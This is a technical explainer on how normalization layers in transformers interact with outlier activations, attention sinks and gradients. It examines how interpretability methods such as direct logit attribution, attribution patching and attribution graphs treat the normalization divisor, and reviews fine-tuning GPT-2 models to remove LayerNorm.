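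An outlier of constant size does make r vary. Suppose the outlier always has the value c, while the other coordinates have a combined length s that depends on the token. After normalization, their combined length is √d · s/√(s² + c²). Without an outlier, this is √d for every s, so the output doesn't depend on the vector's original length. With c = 20, raising s from 5 to 10 raises the factor s/√(s² + c²) from 0.24 to 0.45. The outlier preserves information about length that normalization would otherwise discard. The Jacobian leads to the same conclusion. If x points mostly along the outlier, the division mainly removes changes in that direction, and changes in the other coordinates survive.

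Qiu and colleagues tested their hypothesis by training models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens. Some had gated attention, which scales the output of attention by factors computed from the input and reduces both attention sinks and massive activations. In others, they clipped the stream's values at a fixed limit. A gated normalization layer multiplies each normalized coordinate by a factor between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from the normalized vector.

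| Training setup | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Standard, clipped at 100 | training diverged | none |
| Standard, clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and gated normalization | 430 | 1.951 |

Clipping harmed the standard model most, where it also removes massive activations. With gated attention, even a limit of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. Residual sinks therefore seem useful but not essential, and differences this small could partly reflect chance.

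A variant of the gate gives better evidence that the outliers serve to rescale the other coordinates. It multiplies the whole normalized vector by a single number, which is also the only effect a larger divisor has on those coordinates. This variant reduced residual sinks about as much as separate factors for each coordinate did, though it changed the loss little. A learned scale before the division can also take over part of the outliers' role. Qiu and colleagues did not investigate why such rescaling helps training.

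### Tokens whose normalized vectors are nearly constant

Massive activations also raise the divisor, but by so much that normalization shrinks the rest of the vector to near zero. They occur on only a few tokens, mostly the first token of a text and delimiters such as periods. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that in seven Llama and Qwen models, over 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produce them when placed first.

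Write such a token's stream vector as x = βs + t, where s is a fixed direction of length 1 and t is the part specific to the token. If β is much larger than ‖t‖, then

N(x) ≈ √d · s

If β is 100 times ‖t‖, the error is at most about 0.6 degrees, so the following layers receive almost the same vector regardless of the token. Sun and colleagues confirmed this in Llama 2 7B. The vectors of these tokens differed until an early MLP added the massive activations, after which their cosine similarity approached 1.

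A constant input vector works like an extra learned parameter. An attention head turns it into a constant key, and queries can match this key when the head has little useful information to collect, which creates an attention sink. The token-specific part t remains in the stream at full size, and later layers can read it again once the last layers cancel the massive activations.

To see whether attention sinks need massive activations, Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using different normalization layers. One alternative, DynamicTanh, has no shared divisor and passes each coordinate separately through a bounded S-shaped function. The sink ratio in the table measures how many attention heads concentrate on a sink token.

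| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer inputs only (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Layer inputs and outputs | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Outputs, queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Normalizing a layer's output limits how much the layer can add to the residual stream at once, which explains the smaller activations. Perplexity did not get worse, and attention sinks remained common in every version, so the sinks don't depend on massive activations.

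Qiu and colleagues had less success with DynamicTanh, which raised their model's loss by about 0.25. The difference may come from the learning rate. Their standard model trained at a peak rate of 0.0043, while the DynamicTanh model diverged at 0.001 and finished training only at 0.0005. Sun and colleagues used 0.0003 for their standard model. A shared divisor may therefore matter more for fast, stable training than for what the finished model can compute.

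### Massive activations and gradients

Once a massive activation dominates the vector, making it larger has little effect on the forward pass. Chen and colleagues examined the backward pass, which computes the gradients for training, to explain why these activations grow so large.

An attention head adds the value vector v_s of token s to the output of each later token t, multiplied by the attention weight a_ts. If g_t is the gradient at the output for token t, the gradient at the value vector is

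Σ a_ts g_t

where the sum runs over token s itself and all later tokens. When many tokens attend to the first one, their gradients therefore accumulate there. Chen and colleagues call this a gradient sink. They compared the gradient at the first token's normalized attention input with the average over the next 31 tokens. It was typically 10 to 100 times as large, both in models they trained themselves and in public models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

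On its way back to the stream, this gradient passes through the normalization Jacobian. Its length can grow by at most a factor of

max |gᵢ| / RMS(x)

where gᵢ are the learned gains. A stream vector that is 100 times longer thus sends back a gradient about 100 times smaller. In the measurements, attention amplified gradients most at tokens with massive activations, but normalization also shrank them most there, so the total gradient in the stream usually changed little from layer to layer.

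If massive activations are a response to large gradients, weakening the gradients should make them smaller. Chen and colleagues tested this with a modification called V-scale, which replaces each value vector v with

v · ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C)

Here C is a learned constant. Sink tokens usually have short value vectors, so V-scale weakens their gradients most. In a 300-million-parameter model, V-scale lowered the median gradient ratio at the first token from 40.3 to 5.6. The first token's activations became much smaller, but the attention sinks remained.

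V-scale also shortens value vectors in the forward pass, which could have caused the change. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a control model that used the original values in the forward pass and applied V-scale only to the gradients. Massive activations shrank in this model too, which is strong evidence that gradients help cause them. Massive activations don't appear to be necessary for a good model, since V-scale left a 1-billion-parameter model's perplexity on Wikipedia text almost unchanged (22.83 compared with 22.84).

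The bound shows that a longer vector would reduce the gradient, but it is less clear how training produces the longer vectors. The Jacobian removes the gradient's component along x, so the gradient passed back through normalization does not directly lengthen x.

When Sun and colleagues computed the training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096, the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 13.0%, but the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 38,470. This is hard to explain if attention sinks are the main cause of massive activations, because one would then expect fewer sinks to make the activations smaller. The sink ratio doesn't measure gradients directly, though, so the gradients at the first token may still have been large. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the data, the optimizer and numerical precision could also play a part.

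The forward and backward explanations are compatible, because a trained model can use massive activations to create a constant vector even if gradients made them larger than necessary for that.

### Why the large directions lie on coordinates

None of these uses of the divisor requires a large coordinate. The divisor depends only on the length of x, so a large component along any direction rescales the rest in the same way. A reading matrix V removes the component along a direction u if Vu = 0, whatever the angle between u and the axes, and a constant vector √d · s produces a constant key for any s. All of these effects therefore remain when the trained model is rotated.

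Per-coordinate gains may be one reason large directions lie on coordinates. A single small gain suppresses a coordinate for all the matrices that multiply the normalized vector. Suppressing a direction at an angle to the axes requires each of those matrices to learn to map it close to zero. But the gains can't be the only reason, since models without them develop outlier coordinates too.

Adam remains the better-supported explanation for why the outliers align with coordinate axes. Qiu and colleagues reduced the outliers considerably while still training with Adam, but this is consistent with that explanation. The benefit of rescaling could explain why some direction becomes large, and Adam could explain why that direction lies on a coordinate axis. A layer can also depend on the axes without producing large outliers. DynamicTanh treats every coordinate separately, yet models trained with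 it had far smaller outliers than those trained with RMSNorm.

One could test this by training a model with scalar gains and an optimizer that doesn't favor the axes, then looking for a direction along which activations are large on most tokens but that the reading matrices project out. Kurtosis could miss such a direction, but the largest eigenvalue of the average of xxᵀ over tokens would reveal it in any basis.

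## How analysts trace computation through normalization

Researchers who trace computation inside a transformer try to split a result, such as one token's logit, into contributions from individual heads, neurons or features. This is easy where everything between a component and the result is linear, because a linear map of a sum is the sum of the mapped parts. But every path through the residual stream crosses at least one normalization layer. The usual solution is to move the linear parts of normalization into the weights and treat the remaining divisor as a constant. The contributions then add up exactly to the result for a single run of the model, but they leave out any effect a component has by changing the divisor.

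### Folding, centering and freezing

The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Fold the gains and biases of the normalization layers into the matrices that read their output.
2. In a LayerNorm model, center everything that writes to the stream, so that only a division by the root mean square remains.
3. Run the model on the input being studied and record the divisor of each normalization layer at each token.
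4. Treat these divisors as constants. Each normalization then multiplies its input by a fixed number.

The first two steps preserve the model's function on every input. The last two give a linear description that applies only to the recorded input. If the final stream vector is c₀ + c₁ + … + c_k and r is the recorded divisor of the last normalization, the logit of a token with unembedding row u is

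u·c₀/r + u·c₁/r + … + u·c_k/r

plus a constant from the folded bias.

TransformerLens, an open-source library for inspecting language models, can carry out the first two steps. Its documentation page *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* describes these options:

| Option | Change to the stored weights | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| fold_ln | multiplies reading matrices by the gains and moves the normalization bias into the next layer's bias | none |
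| center_writing_weights | subtracts the mean over coordinates from everything that writes to the stream | none with LayerNorm |
| center_unembed | subtracts the average unembedding row from every token's row | shifts all logits equally, so probabilities stay the same |
| fold_value_biases | moves the value biases of attention heads into the layer's output bias | none |

The last two options don't involve normalization, but they make attributions easier to read. Without center_unembed, a component can appear important because it raises every token's logit by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax output. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so its value bias adds the same vector to the stream for every input. Moving that vector to the layer's output bias separates it from what the head computed for this input.

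An RMSNorm model needs different settings. Its layers use the mean of the residual stream, so centering the weights that write to the stream would change what the model computes. RMSNorm also has no bias to fold. The folding function has another setting that centers weights after folding, and according to TransformerLens's guidance, this should also be off for RMSNorm.

Older versions of the library applied these changes by default when loading a model. Since version 3, the recommended loading method keeps the original weights, and users have to request the changes. Two people who load the same model can therefore have different stored weights and different stream vectors. According to *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, running direct logit attribution on the unprocessed weights gives wrong attributions. The changes overwrite the original weights, so users have to reload the model to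 get them back.

Centering the unembedding shifts the processed model's logits, so they do not match the original's. The same page warns of this mismatch but attributes it to folding, which preserves the logits apart from rounding error.

Rounding error matters more in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many MLPs, because a tiny numerical difference can change which MLPs process a token. For Mixtral in half precision, *Special Cases* reports logit errors with a standard deviation of about 0.002, and recommends skipping the weight changes for such models.

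### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution passes one component's output through the final normalization, with the divisor frozen, and then through the unembedding. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.ActivationCache* normalizes the component with the divisor stored during the run. According to the documentation, that divisor is computed from the whole residual stream at that token. Normalizing a component by its own length instead would make a tiny output look as large as a huge one.

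The function can also measure the difference between two tokens' logits. For a prompt in which John gives something to Mary, this shows which components raise the logit for "Mary" relative to "John". Components that raise both names' logits equally don't affect the difference.

Suppose the final stream vector is (3, 4), and one head contributed (0, 4). Leaving out the constant √d, normalization divides by the length, 5, and returns (0.6, 0.8). With that divisor frozen, the head's contribution is

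(0, 4)/5 = (0, 0.8)

If the head had written nothing, the stream would have been (3, 0) and the normalized vector (1, 0). The head therefore changed the normalized vector by

(0.6, 0.8) − (1, 0) = (−0.4, 0.8)

The two calculations agree on the second coordinate, but the frozen one leaves out the fall in the first. If a token's logit depends only on the first coordinate, the frozen calculation gives this head an attribution of 0, although removing the head would raise the logit from 0.6 to 1.

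Freezing the normalization scale can also overstate a component's direct effect. If a component contributes (1.5, 2) to the same stream, (3, 4), its frozen contribution is (0.3, 0.4), half of the normalized total. Removing the component leaves (1.5, 2), which still normalizes to (0.6, 0.8), so its direct effect is zero.

Frozen contributions have the advantage of summing to the normalized vector. The remaining part of the stream, (3, 0), has a frozen contribution of (0.6, 0), which brings the total to (0.6, 0.8). Removal effects don't sum to the normalized vector. Removing (3, 0) changes it by (0.6, −0.2), and the two removal effects sum to (0.2, 0.6). Direct logit attribution therefore divides the logit into parts exactly, but only approximates the effect of removing one.

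The same divisor appears in the logit lens, which decodes the stream at an intermediate layer as if it were the final one. The TransformerLens documentation shows this for a very small model given the prompt "Why did the chicken cross the". The word "road" ranks 4,443rd at the start of the network and 7th at the end. The choice of divisor doesn't affect these ranks, because a positive divisor rescales all the scores equally (leaving aside any constant bias). It does change the probabilities, so the lens is less reliable for judging how confident a model is at an intermediate layer than for judging which token it favors.

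### The measured error in GPT-2 Small

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how far direct logit attribution is from the true direct effect. With y for the final stream vector, c for a head's output and U for the unembedding, they computed

direct effect = U LN(y) − U LN(y − c)

where the second term uses a new divisor. They did this for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, always for the logit of the correct next token. They then divided the average absolute difference between the two measures by the average absolute direct effect.

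The error was 49.07% (95% confidence interval 29.92% to 66.10%). In a copy of the model fine-tuned with its normalization unchanged, the error was 57.85% (38.52% to 74.52%). In a copy fine-tuned to work with constant divisors, it was exactly zero, as it must be when the last step is linear.

An error of half the effect seems too large for single heads, which usually change the length of the stream only slightly. The formula for the error explains how it can happen. Let L be the logit contribution of everything except c, computed with the frozen divisor. Then

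direct effect − attribution = L · (1 − ‖y‖/‖y − c‖)

The error from treating the normalization scale as fixed depends on the size of the rest of the logit, not on the size of the head's own contribution. Suppose the other components contribute 20 to a logit, and a head contributes 0.1 while making the residual stream vector 1% longer. Normalization then reduces the other components' contribution by about 0.2, so the head's true direct effect is about −0.1, while the attribution gives +0.1.

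This also means the 49% does not apply to every use of the method. For a difference between two logits, L is the difference that the other components produce, which may be much smaller than either logit. The figure also can't serve as an error bar for one head, because it is an average weighted toward heads with large effects, and Baroni and colleagues found no consistent ratio between error and effect in individual samples.

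Analysts can calculate the direct effect of removing a component exactly, without freezing the normalization scale. The calculation needs only the final stream vector and the component's output, so it takes one more normalization per component but no further run of the model. Freezing the scale is better when the contributions must add up to the logit.

The frozen version gives almost no credit to entropy neurons, which lower the model's confidence by lengthening the stream.

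### Indirect effects

A component's direct effect, even when computed exactly, covers only the path from that component straight to the logits. A head can also affect the logits by changing what later layers compute.

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) gives an example from a study of sign errors in mathematics. Some late attention heads in a Gemma model had zero direct logit attribution, but removing them on integration-by-parts problems changed how strongly the model favored the sign it wrote. These heads acted only through later MLPs.

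*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) ranks three sources of error in direct scores for early heads, from least to most serious: the final normalization, later attention heads that amplify or cancel a head's output, and later MLPs that transform it nonlinearly. The final normalization uses the same divisor for all heads at a given token, so leaving it out doesn't change their ranking there, but it does distort the size of the scores and comparisons between tokens. The ranking can still differ if heads are ranked by the effect of removing them rather than by their share of the logit, because each removal changes the length of the residual stream, and so the divisor, by a different amount.

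Removing a component and rerunning the rest of the model captures both kinds of effect, but the result is hard to compare with a direct attribution. Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that later components often compensate for a missing attention head. The compensation is usually incomplete, varies between prompts, and sometimes overshoots. The final normalization can contribute to it without any learned backup mechanism. If removing a head reduces the norm of the residual stream, the normalization layer divides by a smaller number, and all the remaining contributions grow.

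### Estimating the divisor from the weights

Freezing requires an input, which is a problem for researchers who want to read an attention pattern directly from the weights. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) instead estimates the divisor for the first layer of GPT-2 Small, where the stream is the sum of a token embedding and a position vector. In one part of the calculation, it approximates the length of this sum by

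√(‖p‖² + C²)

where p is the position vector and C is the midpoint of the range of embedding lengths. The formula treats the two vectors as perpendicular and all embeddings as equally long.

The estimate is poor for tokens near the attending token, which matter most because most first-layer heads give the majority of their attention to the previous 50 tokens. The paper therefore rewrites the position term relative to the attending token's position. This relative term is small for nearby tokens, so an error in the divisor has little effect on their attention scores.

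### Attribution patching

Activation patching tests what a component does by copying its activation from one run into another. In a standard example, the clean prompt says that John and Mary go to a store and John gives a bag to someone, so the right answer is "Mary". The corrupted prompt has Mary give the bag, so the right answer becomes "John". If copying one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run restores "Mary", that activation carries the information about who is giving.

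This takes a separate run for every activation tested. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes a faster approximation. Let m be the quantity of interest, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The estimated effect of patching an activation a is

(a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∇m

where ∇m is the gradient of m with respect to a in the corrupted run. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all activations at once. For every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster.

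In his tests on GPT-2 Small, the approximation worked well for the outputs of attention heads and of most layers, but badly for the first MLP and for the whole residual stream. He had expected it to work almost perfectly for patches to the stream near the last layer, because little except the unembedding remains after that point. He blamed LayerNorm for the failure.

The gradient of normalization is zero along the stream vector, so a gradient estimate omits that part of a large change. Suppose the corrupted stream is (5, 0), the clean stream is (0, 5), and m is the second normalized coordinate minus the first. Patching in the clean stream changes the normalized vector from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which raises m by 2, from −1 to 1. The gradient at the corrupted stream gives an estimated change of (0, 1), which would raise m by only 1.

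To fix this, Nanda proposes treating the divisor as a constant when computing the gradient. In the example, this predicts the exact change, (−5, 5)/5 = (−1, 1). When the whole stream is patched just before one normalization, the prediction is exact whenever the clean and corrupted vectors have the same length, whatever the angle between them. If the clean vector is 10% longer, the method overestimates its normalized value by 10%. Nanda considers the method reasonable unless the model uses the division for computation, in which case he considers it badly wrong.

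Baroni and colleagues tested how much of attribution patching's error comes from LayerNorm in practice, using 480 prompts like the one about John and Mary. They compared activation patching and attribution patching on the residual stream before each block, in GPT-2 Small and in the two fine-tuned copies. If LayerNorm were the main source of error, attribution patching should have been more accurate in the copy with constant divisors.

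Removing LayerNorm did not make the method more accurate. In each layer, the absolute errors were summed over token positions, and the total for the model without LayerNorm was subtracted from the total for the fine-tuned model with it. The difference averaged −0.026 across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so removing LayerNorm made the errors slightly larger if anything. The paper concludes that other nonlinearities probably limit the method. The version published at ICLR in 2026, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, reports the same result.

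The size of the difference between the prompts may explain why LayerNorm mattered so little. Suppose the corrupted and clean streams are s − tw and s + tw, where s is what they share, w is a unit vector perpendicular to s, and both streams have length ℓ. Patching changes the normalized stream along w by 2t/ℓ, while the gradient predicts

(2t/ℓ) · (1 − t²/ℓ²)

If the part that distinguishes the prompts is a tenth as long as the residual stream, the error at one normalization is 1%. The error rises to 50% when that part makes up half the squared length. Two prompts that differ in a single name probably share most of their content at most positions. Small errors could still accumulate over many layers, so this calculation alone doesn't rule out LayerNorm.

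Attribution patching's linear approximation can fail more completely at the other nonlinearities. Nanda points out that the gradient of a softmax is close to zero when an attention weight is near 0 or 1. Attribution patching then predicts almost no effect, even if the patch changes that weight a lot. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two kinds of failure that make the method miss important components, and developed a corrected variant.

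The experiment by Baroni and colleagues is good evidence against LayerNorm being the main source of error, but it covers one small model, one task and one kind of activation. It also doesn't test Nanda's remedy of freezing the divisor, which changes only the estimate. Removing LayerNorm changes the model and therefore the result of activation patching.

### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's circuit tracing also freezes the divisors, but does so to map a whole computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a trained network whose units, called features, read the stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. Only a few features are active at a time, and many are easier to interpret than neurons.

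For each prompt, analysts freeze the attention patterns and normalization divisors at their values in the original model. They also add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's. The resulting model reproduces the original activations and logits on that prompt, and each feature's input is a linear function of the earlier active features, the token embeddings and the error terms.

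An attribution graph shows these linear effects as edges. Suppose a source feature has activation a and writes the vector w, and a target feature reads the normalized stream at the same token through a vector v. With r for the divisor at the target's layer, the direct path contributes

a · (v·w) / r

to the edge. A path through an attention head, which carries information from an earlier token, also includes the attention weight, the head's value and output matrices, and the divisor at the head's input. Each normalization along a path thus adds one constant factor.

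The edges into a feature sum exactly to its input in the recorded run, apart from constant biases, but they don't reliably predict what happens if a source is removed. Take the stream (3, 4) again, where one source wrote (3, 0) and another wrote (0, 4). If a target feature reads the sum of the two normalized coordinates, its edges are 0.6 and 0.8, and its input is 1.4. The edges imply that removing the second source would leave an input of 0.6, but the removal also reduces the divisor from 5 to 3, so the input becomes 1.

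If the target reads only the first coordinate, the graph has no edge from the second source to the target. Yet removing that source raises the target's input from 0.6 to 1, because the source made the stream longer and so reduced the first coordinate after normalization. The graph doesn't capture this kind of inhibition.

This matters most when a few components control the divisor, as on tokens with massive activations. In a frozen graph, the other components at such a token would have very weak edges to anything that reads the stream there. The graph would correctly show their small influence, but not which component had weakened them. Identifying that component requires examining the divisor.

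The squared length of the stream offers a simple way to do this. For a stream x that is a sum of components c₀, …, c_k, each component's share of the squared length is

(cᵢ·x) / ‖x‖²

The shares add up to 1 and don't change if the model is rotated. In the example, they are 0.36 for (3, 0) and 0.64 for (0, 4). A share can be negative if a component partly cancels the others.

### Relevance propagation

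Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from an output, such as a logit, and distributes its value backward through the network. At each layer, a fixed rule, usually one that preserves the total, divides the relevance of the outputs among the inputs. The relevance that reaches each input token is its score for how much it contributed to the output.

A simple rule is to multiply each input by its gradient. This gives the right total for a linear layer, but fails for normalization. Let f be the first coordinate of x/‖x‖, which is 0.6 at x = (3, 4). The gradient of f is (0.128, −0.096), and multiplying it by the input gives (0.384, −0.384), which sums to 0. The total is zero for every x and every f computed from the normalized vector, since making x slightly longer doesn't change f. (The constant ε leaves a tiny remainder.)

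In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) therefore treat the divisor as a constant during the backward pass but still account for the mean subtraction. In the example, which has no mean subtraction, the relevances become (0.6, 0) and sum to the output.

*AttnLRP*, by Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), uses an even simpler rule for normalization, passing the relevance of each output coordinate unchanged to the same input coordinate. For RMSNorm, this is the same as freezing the divisor, because with the divisor frozen each output coordinate is a fixed multiple of one input coordinate. The two rules can differ for LayerNorm, where every output also depends slightly on all the inputs through their mean. Converting the model to RMSNorm by centering the weights that write to the residual stream removes this difference.

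The gradient rule and the frozen rule are closely related. For a component c and an output f that is a linear function of the normalized stream, gradient times input equals

frozen contribution − (share of squared length) · f

The component (0, 4) has a frozen contribution of 0 to the first coordinate and a share of 0.64, so its gradient score is 0 − 0.64 · 0.6 = −0.384. The score is negative because this component makes the stream longer, which shrinks the first coordinate of the output. But the shares add up to 1, so the corrections cancel the whole output and the gradient scores sum to zero. If the divisor is frozen, the contributions sum to the output again, but they leave out each component's effect on the stream's length.

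The effect of removing the component is −0.4, and neither score equals it. The gradient score is close here, but for the second coordinate it is 0.288, while the removal effect and the frozen contribution are both 0.8.

Relevance scores for individual coordinates also depend on the stored basis. Rotating the example by 45 degrees turns x into (−0.71, 4.95) and the readout vector for the first coordinate into (0.71, 0.71). With a frozen divisor, the relevances change from (0.6, 0) to (−0.1, 0.7) but still sum to 0.6. The contribution of a head, neuron or feature is a dot product with its whole output vector, so rotation doesn't change it. Scores for these components are therefore safer to interpret than scores for individual coordinates.

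*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) applies these rules to attribution patching. It replaces the ordinary gradient with relevance propagation coefficients, which treat the normalization divisor as a constant. The method needs no more passes through the model than standard attribution patching, and the paper reports that its results agree more closely with activation patching, particularly for the residual stream and MLP outputs. RelP also changes how relevance passes through activation functions and attention, so the improvement may not come from holding the divisor constant.

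## Removing normalization from trained models

Freezing a divisor gives a linear description of a single run. If the divisor were the same constant for every token of every text, the description would hold for all inputs, and the neighboring weights could absorb the normalization layer. Researchers have fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work this way, which made their predictions slightly worse. These models are easier to analyze than the originals but differ from them in several ways. The lengths and angles of their residual stream vectors depend on how the weights are stored.

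### Replacing the divisor with a constant

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, first did this with GPT-2 Small. Earlier work had found that the standard deviation of the stream's coordinates varies little, except at the first token of a text and at the end-of-text token that separates documents. He therefore replaced each LayerNorm with

F(x) = g ⊙ (x − μ) / s + b

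where s is a fixed number for that layer, the average standard deviation over some sample text. A token whose standard deviation is exactly s gets the same result as before. A vector with twice that standard deviation comes out twice as long, whereas LayerNorm would have given both the same length.

Making this change everywhere at once destroyed the model. Its loss became undefined or stayed far above 20, although guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8. So Heimersheim removed the normalization layers gradually while fine-tuning the model, in this order:

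1. the normalization before each MLP
2. the normalization before the queries and keys
3. the normalization before the values
4. the final normalization

Queries, keys and values normally share one normalization layer, but he treated the values separately because they were more sensitive to its removal. He also gave first tokens their own, larger constant, and did the same for end-of-text tokens where necessary. He removed these exceptions last.

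Heimersheim's best model reached a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data. A control model, fine-tuned the same way but with its normalization intact, reached 2.966. On the Pile, a more varied collection, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. He estimates that a 0.05 increase in loss is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters. When he removed many normalization layers at once, the loss on OpenWebText never fell below 3.1.

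### From GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 XL

Baroni, Heimersheim and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. They removed the layers in the same order and recomputed each layer's average standard deviation on every batch until they replaced that layer. GPT-2 XL has 48 blocks, so it required 145 replacements, four to six training steps apart.

They also added an auxiliary loss that makes stream vectors more equal in length:

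λ · average of (σ − σ̂)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of one token's vector just before the final normalization, and λ is the penalty's weight. The target σ̂ is the average σ over all tokens except first tokens and end-of-text tokens. The penalty still applies to these excluded tokens, so it pushes their unusually long vectors toward ordinary size. An earlier version of the method without this penalty worked for GPT-2 Small but not for the larger models.

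Training could still become unstable even with the auxiliary loss. Removing the MLP normalizations raised the loss most sharply, but exploding gradients, which can ruin a run, were most common while the value normalizations were being removed. In some runs, Baroni and colleagues could remove the normalization before all MLPs, or before all queries and keys, in one step, but they always had to remove the value normalizations one at a time.

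The table compares the original models, controls fine-tuned for the same number of steps, and the models without LayerNorm. The filtered Pile leaves out texts containing tokens that don't occur in OpenWebText.

| Model | Steps | OpenWebText: original | Control | No LayerNorm | Filtered Pile: original | Control | No LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 300 | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
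| Medium | 500 | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 600 | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 800 | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

On OpenWebText, removing LayerNorm raised loss by 0.014 to 0.067 relative to the controls. The models without LayerNorm had lower loss than the originals there, but only because they had just trained on similar text. On the filtered Pile they did worse than the originals, partly because of the fine-tuning itself. In GPT-2 Large, for example, the control's loss was 0.073 higher than the original's, and removing LayerNorm added only 0.009.

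Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap to the controls, so LayerNorm seems to provide a small, lasting benefit. The method scales well from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 XL, which has about 12 times as many parameters but needed fewer than three times as many steps, each with about half a million tokens.

### A failure on three texts

On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130.22, compared with 2.44 for the original. The median loss per token was nearly the same, at 1.09 without LayerNorm and 1.01 for the original.

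Baroni and colleagues traced the high average to three of the 10,000 texts. If these three texts account for the entire excess, their average loss was more than 400,000 per token. The high losses began at formatting characters, such as a tab after a line break, in combinations that the fine-tuning data did not contain. In one piece of code, the loss was 51 at the first such tab and later reached about 600,000.

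LayerNorm makes losses this large practically impossible. A normalized vector has a length of at most √d, so once the gain is folded away, the difference between two tokens' logits is at most

√d · ‖u − u′‖

plus a constant, where u and u′ are the tokens' unembedding rows. With a constant divisor there is no such limit. A stream vector that is 1,000 times too long gives logits that are about 1,000 times too large, and every later layer also receives it at full size.

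The average of 130.22 is therefore a poor measure of how well the model predicts ordinary text. But the failure is serious because it shows that a model can lose protection against unusual inputs while its loss on ordinary text barely changes.

### What changed inside the models

In the original GPT-2 Medium, an early attention layer increases the length of the first token's stream vector from about 500 to 3,600, almost ten times the length at other positions. Without LayerNorm, the first token's vector stays between about 300 and 500 throughout the network. The auxiliary loss encourages this, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in runs without it. A constant divisor would pass a vector of length 3,600 to the next layer at nearly ten times the usual size, so training puts strong pressure on the model to stop producing such vectors.

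Attention sinks declined much less. Baroni and colleagues measured the share of heads in which the first token receives at least 30% of all attention. It fell from 55.3% (95% confidence interval 53.1% to 58.1%) to 45.3% (42.0% to 48.5%). This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that sinks do not depend on massive activations.

Confidence neurons, which Stolfo and colleagues call entropy neurons, had no measurable effect once LayerNorm was removed. The same three were present in the original GPT-2 Medium, the control and the model without LayerNorm. In the original, replacing their activations with their averages lowered the entropy of the predictions by more than 3% and changed the loss by about 0.1%. In the model without LayerNorm, neither changed measurably. This is strong evidence that these neurons act through the final divisor. Their weights probably survived because 500 training steps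 are too few for weight decay to remove them.

GPT-2 Medium also became overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its expected calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first error as 0.0019, but with a confidence interval from 0.018 to 0.020.)

Losing the confidence neurons may explain some of this, but fine-tuning may contribute too. The figures for Medium compare the new model with the original, not with the control. GPT-2 XL has figures for all three models, with an entropy of 2.396 in the original, 2.358 in the control and 2.381 without LayerNorm. Fine-tuning alone lowered entropy more than fine-tuning while removing LayerNorm. Calibration still got slightly worse without LayerNorm, with an error of 0.025 compared with 0.022 for the other two.

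Baroni and colleagues disabled the three confidence neurons in the GPT-2 Small control. Its entropy then matched that of the model without LayerNorm, but the losses still differed by about 0.06. Missing confidence neurons can therefore explain why the model without LayerNorm has lower entropy, but not why its predictions are worse.

### Can these models stand in for the originals?

Experiments by Baroni and colleagues support the claim that a model close to GPT-2 can predict ordinary text almost as well without LayerNorm. This is narrower than their conclusion that LayerNorm cannot play a substantial role in language modeling. The original model relies on LayerNorm's divisors, since it fails if they suddenly become constant. Fine-tuning may have changed other parts of the network to perform the same function or, as with the long first-token vectors, removed the need for it.

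Heimersheim argues that the model's quick recovery makes it unlikely that freezing the divisors hides important behavior. This evidence is indirect, because analysts who freeze divisors use the value recorded for each token, which reproduces the original run exactly, while his fine-tuned models use one constant for all tokens. Freezing is also known to hide the effect of confidence neurons, and the fine-tuned models no longer show that effect.

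Whether a model without normalization is a good substitute for the original depends on the research question. The three versions of GPT-2 Small gave similar results under attribution patching, which suggests that they process the names in the prompts about John and Mary similarly. The substitute is a poor choice for studying first tokens, confidence or reactions to unusual text, where the measured differences are large.

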